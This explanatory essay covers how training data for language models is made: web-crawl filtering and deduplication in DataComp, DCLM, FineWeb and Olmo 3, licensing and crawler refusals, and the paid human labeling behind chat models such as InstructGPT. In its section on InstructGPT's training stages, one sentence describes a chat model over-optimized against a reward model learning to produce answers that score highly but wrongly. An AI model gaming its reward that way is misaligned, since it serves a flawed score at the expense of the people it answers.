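In 2023 and 2024 the NeurIPS dataset track published DataComp, DCLM and FineWeb, which compared training sets the way earlier researchers had compared models. Each study trained the same model on different selections of web data and measured how much the selection mattered. Better data sometimes improved a model as much as several times more computing power. But other people had made nearly all of that data for their own purposes, so the studies could curate it but could not supply what the web lacks.

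### Researchers always wanted more data

The field never neglected the amount of data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) explained that he and his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig wanted researchers to stop looking for elegant theories and rely on large amounts of data instead. The abstract, which the newsletter KDnuggets (2009) reprinted, concerns noisy, unlabeled data that other people generate, so even this early argument was for data that researchers would not have to make themselves.

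Language models later made the demand precise. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *N* be the number of parameters in a model, meaning the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. Training then takes about

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computing, a model does nearly as well as it can when *D* is 20 times *N*. Putting that into the formula gives C = 120N², so a company with 100 times the computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. A model with 6.9 billion parameters needs 138 billion tokens.

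This rule, one of the *scaling laws*, gives the number of tokens regardless of what they contain. There was little public research on content. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DataComp* that researchers had run thousands of experiments on the details of algorithms but often treated a dataset as a single block, without investigating its parts.

Companies that train language models may have known much more about methods of choosing training text than they published. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as closely guarded trade secrets. The shortage of papers is therefore good evidence that public research neglected the subject, but weak evidence that companies did.

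### From a web crawl to training text

Most public research starts with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies three to five billion new web pages a month and gives the copies away. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 60 percent of the data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came from Common Crawl.

The Allen Institute for AI published every step it took to turn these pages into training text for its Olmo 3 models. The process, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), began with 104 crawls from 2013 to 2024.

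| Stage | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the pages | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rules and the English filter | 38.7 billion | 15.3% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.7 billion | 5.0% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| After choosing by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

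**Extraction.** Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each web page, but much of the clutter from menus, buttons and advertisements remains in it. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper on DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the same small model on text from three extraction programs. They scored it on 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The model scored 20.7 with Common Crawl's version and 24.1 and 24.5 with the two stricter programs.

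Simple rules then remove bad pages with little computation. For Olmo 3, limits on length removed 40 percent of all documents, limits on symbols 22 percent, and a check for repetition within a page 13 percent. The English filter removed only 2.4 percent, probably because earlier rules had already removed many pages in other languages.

Filtering rules can also remove good pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard set of rules would have kept only 33 percent of its documents, while a looser set kept 87 percent. One standard rule rejects any page on which fewer than 80 percent of the characters are letters, which removes pages full of mathematical formulas.

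**Deduplication.** Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, Olmo 3's developers broke each page into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity *J* of two pages is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. Comparing every pair among 12.7 billion pages would take far too long, so the developers used MinHash, a method that gives each page a list of numbers. Any one number matches between two pages with probability *J*. They divided the list into 26 groups of 11 and treated two pages as possible copies if all 11 numbers in any group matched. The chance of this is

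1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶,

which is about 90 percent for pages with a similarity of 0.8 and about 1 percent for pages with a similarity of 0.5. They then measured the exact similarity of the possible copies and kept the newest version.

More deduplication does not always produce a better model. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 of FineWeb's crawls, 4 trillion tokens remained, and the model hardly improved. For one crawl from 2013, a model trained on the remaining text was worse than one trained on the text they had removed. Good pages tended to reappear in later crawls, so the process had deleted them from the old one and left advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing copies only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens and worked better. Olmo 3's developers instead removed copies everywhere and then repeated the best pages up to seven times.

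A small classifier, trained on examples of good and ordinary text, next scores every page for quality. The choice of good examples matters a lot. DCLM's 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 on the 22 tests when the good examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were instructions with answers plus posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li, Fang and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text.

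Olmo 3's developers sorted the remaining web pages into 24 topics with 20 levels of quality each and discarded the bottom 40 percent of each topic. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted scores. That mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. Scores improved on average but fell on 13 of 54 tests.

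Web pages make up 76 percent of the finished training set, academic PDFs 14 percent and code 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks account for 0.04 percent.

The rules and language filter cost about $11,300 in computer rental, compared with an estimated $2.75 million to train the larger Olmo 3 model. The $11,300 excludes salaries, deduplication and the mixture experiments, so it understates the cost of the data. Still, basic filtering is cheap enough for a university.

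Filtering removes much more of a crawl for languages other than English. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a German language model, describes the filtering of one crawl of 2.3 billion documents. The language filter kept 0.83 percent, and 1.87 million documents (0.08 percent of the crawl) were left after all the rules and deduplication.

### Three experiments on data alone

The three studies used the format of Andrew Ng's contest, with a fixed model and changing data, but at a much larger scale.

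| | DataComp | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 12.8 billion images with captions | 240 trillion tokens | 96 crawls, 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering |
| Model | CLIP, which matches images to text | Language models of 0.4 to 6.9 billion parameters | A language model of 1.7 billion parameters |
| What stayed the same | Model design, settings and number of examples seen | Model design, settings and number of tokens seen | Model design, settings and number of tokens seen |
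| What varied | Filters and added sources | Extraction, deduplication, filters and mixture | Extraction, deduplication and filters |
| Training runs | More than 300 | 416 | More than 70 |

In DataComp, Gadre and colleagues let entrants choose the size of their datasets, because deciding how much to discard is part of the work. Every model trained on the same number of examples, counting repeats, so a model with a smaller dataset went through it more times. At the largest scale, the best filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over the unfiltered data.

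DataComp's final dataset, DataComp-1B, had 1.4 billion pairs. A CLIP model trained on it reached 79.2 percent accuracy, compared with 75.5 percent for OpenAI's CLIP model, which had the same design and used the same amount of computing. A larger model trained on another public dataset reached 78.5 percent but needed nine times as much computing. This is unusually strong evidence for the value of data work, because the first comparison keeps the model design and computing the same and the second shows how much computing the better data saved.

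DCLM's results were similar. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 37.3 percent after training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and 50.8 percent after training on the same number from DCLM's own dataset. Li, Fang and colleagues had an interest in their own dataset doing well, but Li, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan later found an 11-point gap between the same two datasets using a different model.

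A full-size DCLM model reached 64 percent on MMLU, close to the 66 percent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train. The two models differed in more than their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect.

Penedo and colleagues trained two models on separate random samples of each version of FineWeb and averaged their scores, which made it easier to tell real improvements from chance. They collected more than 50 statistics about web pages, turned them into 16 possible filters, and kept the three that helped most. Together, these filters removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

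FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value. A large language model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learned to predict the grades and was used to select the pages. The subset contains 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Training on it instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of science questions.

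These gains are partly circular, because "quality" in these studies mostly means usefulness for a particular set of tests. A filter that prefers textbook-like pages will naturally help a model with school and university exams. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were also worse than models trained on the full FineWeb at predicting some kinds of writing, including Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

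A filter could also favor pages that contain the test questions. Li, Fang and colleagues removed passages overlapping with MMLU from their data and retrained, and the MMLU score did not fall. However, a 2026 paper on Gaperon, a family of French and English models, found that quality filters based on neural networks increase this kind of contamination. DCLM's check covered only two benchmarks, so it cannot rule out the problem for the others.

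The experiments became affordable because datasets rank in nearly the same order whether they are used to train small models or large ones. Across ten ways of curating data, the correlation between the results at the smallest and the second-largest of DCLM's five standard scales was 0.84. A run took 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor at the smallest scale and 3,700 hours at the second-largest. Even so, FineWeb's experiments used an estimated 80,000 processor hours, or about $160,000 at the $2 an hour that Olmo 3's developers assume.

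### Corpora since 2025

By July 2026 researchers had several strong public corpora to compare. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate three-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora and tested the models on ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3% | 28.0% | 3.6% |
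| Dolma 3 (the Olmo 3 corpus) | 45.3% | 40.6% | 3.8% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia) | 45.7% | 36.3% | 2.6% |
| DCLM | 46.3% | 39.2% | 3.7% |
| CuraWeb | 48.1% | 47.2% | 8.2% |

CuraWeb ranked first in its own comparison, and DCLM, published two years earlier, ranked second. Most of CuraWeb's lead over DCLM came from MMLU, a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K. On the other seven benchmarks, it led by only about 0.3 points on average. The larger gains make sense because CuraWeb selected pages for knowledge and reasoning. The comparison may be unfair to Dolma 3, which was designed for a training run of six trillion tokens.

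CuraWeb's makers also loosened the usual rules, and newer work goes further. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (December 1, 2026) replaces both the extraction program and the filters with a language model. The model follows a written description of useful training text and either turns a raw page into clean text or discards it. From the same crawl data, this method kept 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

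The models trained on this text also had up to 12.9 percent lower prediction error on test text, measured in bits per byte, a standard measure, so the gains cannot be compared directly with CuraWeb's test scores. The researchers trained a set of small, fast models to imitate the language model, and these matched 94.6 percent of its decisions to keep or discard a page. The researchers used the small models to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. The result suggests that DCLM's strict filter, which kept only the top tenth of pages, discarded a lot of useful text.

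Other projects now combine existing corpora. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project, which builds open language models, started from 152 open datasets. Its developers removed 2.13 trillion duplicate tokens, sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each group to use. Most of the data came from a few laboratories.

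Developers are also training models on more model-written text. After its main training, Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of more specialized data. Its developers label about 58 billion of these tokens as synthetic, including mathematics problems, code and worked reasoning. This data is new, but mostly generated by programs rather than observed or written by people.

### Choosing text and making text

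Recent work gives data much more attention, but nearly all of it reprocesses text that crawlers had already gathered. All five corpora in the comparison come mainly from Common Crawl. *UltraX* (2026), which edits documents instead of only filtering them, uses five existing web corpora. *DataOrchestra* (2026), which chooses a treatment for each document, takes its general text from four corpora derived from Common Crawl.

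Curation, the kind of data work that became popular, is the closest to the "data processing" that is usually said to be neglected. It is also the kind that most resembles model work, and it suits the way machine learning researchers earn credit, because they can score each dataset by training a fixed model on it.

Defenders of curation can reply that selection made the difference. Anyone could download Common Crawl, so its availability does not explain why DCLM's model did much better than others of the same size. Selection also required judgments, such as whether a page of formulas is garbage and whether a forum post is a better example of good writing than an encyclopedia article. Hall, who works on Marin, says that refining web pages into training text was not simple. The experiments support this reply and make it hard to dismiss curation as routine cleaning.

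But selection is limited to pages that already exist. Better filtering might yield more than 1.87 million good German documents from a crawl, but it cannot yield many in a language with few websites. DataComp provides limited evidence that outside sources help. Adding 109 million pairs from other datasets, less than 1 percent the size of the original pool, raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.2 points over filtered web data. Those pairs also already existed, so the experiment does not show what newly collected data would add.

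Hall lists people who did the original data work, including Wikipedia's editors, people who answered questions on Stack Exchange, and volunteers who digitized old books for Project Gutenberg. Researchers who cite a corpus rarely cite them, much as users of MNIST rarely cited NIST. Hall calls the supply of free text extraordinary luck and argues that no similar supply exists for the later stage of training, when models learn to carry out tasks and developers often have to pay people for data.

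### Licenses and websites that refuse crawlers

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers led by Shayne Longpre, first audited the licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting websites, more than 70 percent of licenses were missing and more than half of those listed were wrong, so developers who wanted to comply often could not find out what the licenses allowed.

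The group then examined websites, which can tell crawlers which pages to avoid in a file called robots.txt and can restrict copying in their terms of service. *terms.txt* (2026) summarizes the results for widely used web corpora. In April 2023 hardly any sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. A year later such restrictions covered more than 5 percent of the tokens in the corpora and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4, an older corpus, and often contradicted robots.txt.

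The quarter is probably the more important figure, since actively maintained sites are likely to have much of the newest and best text. The restrictions matter less for older crawls such as those in DCLM's pool, which ends before 2023, when most of these sites had not yet objected. Old crawls become more valuable as newer ones become less complete, although whether the owners' later refusal should apply to old copies is a separate question.

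Images whose owners have restricted their use are difficult to count. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) searched DataComp's pool for signs of such restrictions, including copyright notices, information stored in the image file, and watermarks. The methods found sets of images that overlapped very little, so a developer who uses only one will miss many restricted images.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines another difficulty, the default settings of website platforms. If a hosting company blocks AI crawlers for all its customers, thousands of sites will appear to refuse although their owners made no decision. Conversely, an owner may object but never change a permissive default. The share of restricted tokens measures what crawlers may take more accurately than what site owners want.

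Outsiders also can't check what developers did with the text used to train most leading models, because it isn't public. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training data from one model to the next, summarizes earlier audits of public web corpora. One found that C4's filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities, and another found that languages in multilingual corpora were badly mislabeled.

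Some developers avoid the problem by using only text they have permission to use. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 983,004 public-domain books from Harvard Library's collection, with records of where each came from. The books contain 242 billion tokens, about 1.6 percent of FineWeb's size. The French company Pleias offers Common Corpus, which it calls the world's largest rights-cleared dataset for language models. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model trained on 20.1 billion tokens of openly licensed text, about a quarter of it legal documents. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is just enough for the model's one billion parameters, but a model 100 times larger would need 100 times as much text.

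### Projects that collected new data

A few projects created data that crawlers could not find. In Mozilla's Common Voice, which began in 2017, volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and others vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. Common Voice has published free recordings in more than 100 languages. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, organized native speakers to translate and label text. Its 2021 dataset marks the names of people, places and organizations in news articles in ten African languages.

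More recently, the African Languages Lab published what Common Crawl describes as the largest validated African text-and-speech dataset to date. Oala and colleagues report that Dina Machuve, a speaker at the 2023 data-centric workshop, discussed how communities in East Africa could help collect farming data.

Projects that record people speaking can't collect as much language as web crawls. Someone reading aloud at 150 words a minute produces about 12,000 tokens an hour, so recording as much language as FineWeb contains would take more than a billion hours. A project to recognize spoken Yoruba needs far less, but it has to ask people for recordings that include enough speakers, accents and street noise.

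## Paid human labeling for chat models

A model trained on web pages learns to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To make a chat model, developers also pay people to write good answers and to judge which answers are better. This work has cost billions of dollars since 2022, but the companies that buy it have published very little about it.

Paid labelers make two main kinds of data for chat models. A *demonstration* is an answer that a person writes to show the model what to do. *Preference data* records which of two or more model answers a person judged better.

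### How OpenAI made the data for InstructGPT

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which explains how they turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

OpenAI first needed prompts written as plain instructions. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 such prompts, so labelers wrote the first ones, basing some on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on these and collected the prompts that people typed into it on a test website, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on their text.

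OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT through the freelancing website Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement with the researchers on the first two tasks and a grade of 6 out of 7 on the third. Choosing people who agree with the researchers makes the data reflect the researchers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT follows the preferences of its labelers and researchers rather than any broader "human values".

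The written instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and a good answer corrects the premise. These aims can conflict, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. The labelers put helpfulness first when they made the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. OpenAI left it to later work to decide when a model should refuse a request.

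For each prompt in the preference data, a labeler read four to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. Ranking saves reading time because a ranking of *K* answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine.

| Dataset | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What labelers added |
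|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Prompts for the last training stage | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 33,207 rankings therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team dropped ties.

The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and rewrote confusing instructions. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The test therefore does not seem to have selected more consistent labelers, although it may have helped in other ways, such as finding people who notice harmful answers.

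Training had three stages. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. It then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the labelers' choices:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible.

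In the last stage, the chat model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm changed the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the chat model close to the version trained on demonstrations, because a model optimized too strongly for the score learns to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### What the labels were worth

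Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT used both new data and a new training method, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

OpenAI also trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. It compared these models with a GPT-3 trained only on the labelers' demonstrations. There were fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, totaling about 620,000 tokens, or roughly as much text as seven novels. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the demonstration-trained model 29.8 percent of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8 percent of the time.

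Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the public datasets, which favored tasks that a program can score, such as classification and short questions. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The small dataset worked better because its makers had looked at what people wanted before deciding what to collect, which is the part of data work that DataPerf could not score. The test prompts came from the same kind of customers as OpenAI's training prompts, so the comparison favored its data, but people collect data for a particular purpose to get that advantage.

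### What developers disclose now

Hardly any leading developer now publishes this much about its labelers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Three of the questions concern human-made data: its source, the instructions given to labelers, and the labelers' pay, location and protections.

These three are among 12 questions on how companies acquire data. IBM answered all 12 adequately, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer seven. Google and Meta answered four each, Anthropic three, OpenAI one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI none. The average was 31 percent.

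OpenAI disclosed less about its labelers' instructions for o3, a 2025 model, than it had for InstructGPT in 2022. The InstructGPT paper reproduced long passages of the instructions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, scores the company zero for instructions, with the entry "Not disclosed", and zero for labor practices.

The companies' own documents mention human labor in general terms. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published with the model, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the model's data sources, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. OpenAI's summary of GPT-5.2's training content, which the EU's AI Act requires, lists "human-generated text" alongside web pages, source code and synthetic data. Neither document states how many people worked on the model or what they did.

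The average score on the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues made many questions stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. The drop in the share of companies that agreed to submit a report, from 74 to 30 percent, is better evidence that they became more secretive, according to figures in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies also published documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025.

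### Where the money went

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, the firm that had supplied some of InstructGPT's labelers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Labeling firms' revenue is a better measure of spending on labels than the price of this deal, which reflects how much Meta wanted the firm and its leader. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Scale's revenue for 2024 was $870 million and that its rival Surge AI, which had taken no outside investment, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

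The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now finds lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge and improve model answers. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build foundation models.

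Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 percent of revenue.

Investors expect the growth to continue. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), twice its valuation a year earlier. But its dependence on a few clients is a risk. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not returned by July.

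In Mercor's funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, chief executive Brendan Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. The argument is plausible, though Foody has an obvious interest in making it. In 2022 almost any careful reader could tell which of two summaries was better, but judging a merger contract drafted by a model takes a lawyer.

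Some of the money now pays for practice environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an accounting program filled with invented invoices, where an AI agent can attempt a task many times while a checking program scores the result. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs them, in July 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's chief executive had already invested in the startup. Some of Mercor's $750 million Series D will also go into such environments, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor's $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026).

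Developers almost never publish how they divide their budgets. IBM, an exception, told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final run of the main training stage. The AI company Writer reported $6 million for computing and about $1.5 million for research and development, with no separate amount for data. IBM's split shows that data can cost more than the main training run, although data processing may include very little new labeling.

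### What the unpaid text would cost

Money for labelers covers only a tiny part of the text that a model learns from. To check their estimate of what the rest would cost, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, Kandpal and Raffel applied it to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which has about 40 million words:

40,000,000 words ÷ 30 words a minute = 1,333,333 minutes, or about 22,222 hours

22,222 hours × $3.85 = about $85,560.

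The encyclopedia's fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. That is nearly 400 times the estimate, partly because the estimate doesn't include time for research, thought or editing.

According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.2's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. By the same method, writing that much would take 4.2 billion hours and cost about $16 billion. The unpaid share of that figure is smaller, because some of the text was synthetic and some came from partners whom OpenAI may have paid. The full $16 billion is about 20 times what Mercor's contractors would earn in a year at the rate of early 2026.

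Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers owe writers compensation, which most developers would find hard to afford. They estimated that the data for one model would cost eight of the ten companies they examined more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of the ten more than their entire annual revenue. They suggest royalties as an alternative to payment in advance, so that writers would share in a model's earnings.

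They also give the main objections to compulsory payment. A programmer who learns a technique from a blog post and then gets a raise owes the blogger nothing, and a model arguably learns the same way. Requiring payment could also leave only the richest companies able to train large models. The first objection is weaker, since a programmer doesn't read every blog in the world and then sell a service that competes with them all. The second is harder to answer, because even the lowest price in the estimate would be too high for universities.

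Some payment has followed legal action. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

### Why the spending produced so few papers

Trade secrecy is one reason that spending on this scale did not make labeling a large research subject. Labeling instructions describe in plain language what a company wants its model to do, so a competitor could copy them quickly, whereas a competitor who reads about a new network design still has to build and train it. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason for secrecy, as Wan and colleagues note, because any detail about training data might help the other side.

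GIZ (2026), Germany's international development agency, found that confidentiality agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy. These agreements may also stop labelers from describing confusing instructions or careless checks, which researchers would need to know about to study label quality.

Confidentiality does not account for all of the missing information. Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point if it explained that a contract forbade disclosure, so a zero usually means that the company did not give even that explanation. IBM's full marks show that disclosure is possible, but its models compete less directly with the strongest chatbots, so it may risk less by disclosing.

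The companies also treat labeling as a service to buy, so it falls outside the research they describe in papers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic commits to working only with platforms that pay crowd workers fairly and follow its standards for their wellbeing. Such a commitment may well help the workers, but the standards are in Anthropic's procurement contracts, where outsiders cannot read them and nobody gets scientific credit for writing them.

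Academic researchers could have filled the gap, but mostly worked on training algorithms. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, observe that research on human feedback has focused more on technical and statistical problems than on the people who give the feedback.

PRISM, one of the few published exceptions, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including two groups of 300 chosen to match the populations of Britain and the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered questions about their background and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then typed their own prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden so that they wouldn't fix on a particular score. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

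Every PRISM rating is linked to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether preferences differ, for example, by age or country. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, gave each answer a single score regardless of who was asking. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the profiles to study models trained for individual users, and notes that few other datasets include the information needed for this.

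### The people who do the labeling

Kandpal and Raffel cite public estimates of labelers' pay that range from about $1 to $50 an hour. Anthropic requires its suppliers to pay labelers at least $16 an hour, according to AFP (2025). OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules on fair pay and safety but gave no figure. Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on their relationships with Scale AI.

Conditions can differ greatly even between people working for the same developer. Of the roughly 40 labelers who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, 19 answered an anonymous survey, in which 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. But *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, who labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through the company Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

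Studies of working conditions are the other published exception, and most come from unions, charities and labor researchers. The Global Fairness Initiative found that companies often misclassify data workers as independent contractors, which denies them legal protections, and often pay them less than a living wage. CWA, an American communications workers' union, argues in a report that researchers know even less about labelers in the United States than about those in poorer countries.

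Outside scrutiny has sometimes led to improvements. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores companies' working conditions out of ten, gave the labeling company Appen a 4. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, including more mental health support for people who check disturbing material and a clearer appeals process. Sama initially scored 0 in 2023, then rose to 5 after it supplied more evidence and made 24 changes, according to a later Fairwork report. Part of that rise may reflect better documentation rather than better conditions. Sama had also invited the assessment, which the worst employers are unlikely to do.

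These reports and machine learning research seldom mention each other, but working conditions affect the data. For example, a labeler who loses money by asking about an unclear instruction will probably guess instead.

### Can models write the labels?

If models could judge answers as well as people do, developers might no longer need most of this labor. InstructGPT was a partial test of this. People ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on those rankings then scored some 256,000 new, unranked answers. In 69.6 percent of cases, its predictions matched the choices of labelers whose rankings it had not been trained on, only slightly less often than labelers agreed with each other. The model could therefore judge many more answers than people had ranked, but it needed their rankings first.

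Later methods used fewer human labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compared pairs of answers using a short list of written principles. Its comparisons replaced human labels about harm, but Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers trained a summarizing model on comparisons made entirely by a language model. People preferred its summaries to those of a baseline model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on human comparisons.

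This is good evidence that models can replace people for simple judgments, but weaker evidence that they can do so for hard ones, because both people and models are good at judging short summaries. The Google experiment also still needed human judges for the final evaluation, which showed that the model's labels had worked.

Replacing several people with one model also removes a safeguard against individual mistakes. If five people each pick the better answer 75 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. A model that is also right 75 percent of the time may make the same mistake every time it is asked, so five of its votes could be no more accurate than one. The human advantage is smaller in practice because people share some biases. But a developer can hire people with different backgrounds, while many models learned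 from much the same web pages.

Practice environments also change the human work. An accountant writes a task once, such as reconciling some invoices, decides what a correct result looks like, and helps build a program that checks it, rather than comparing a hundred attempts herself. The program can then score a million attempts for the price of the computing, but any error in it affects every score. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known benchmark, were broken, which suggests that checking programs often go wrong.

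Mercor's revenue grew fastest when model-written labels were already common, which fits the view that models shift human labeling instead of eliminating it. Mercor also spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. But revenue can grow while the number of labelers falls. For example, a developer that replaces 20 labelers at $3 an hour with one doctor at $120 spends twice as much and employs 19 fewer people.

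There are signs of such a shift. The parent company of Remotasks, a platform for simple labeling tasks, told AFP that it had reduced its operations in Kenya, although it said it had closed individual workers' accounts because they broke its rules. Demand has risen for labeling by professionals such as lawyers, but it may well have fallen for people in Nairobi who used to do simpler work, such as drawing boxes around cars. Labeling firms could show the size of each change by publishing the hours people work at each rate of pay.
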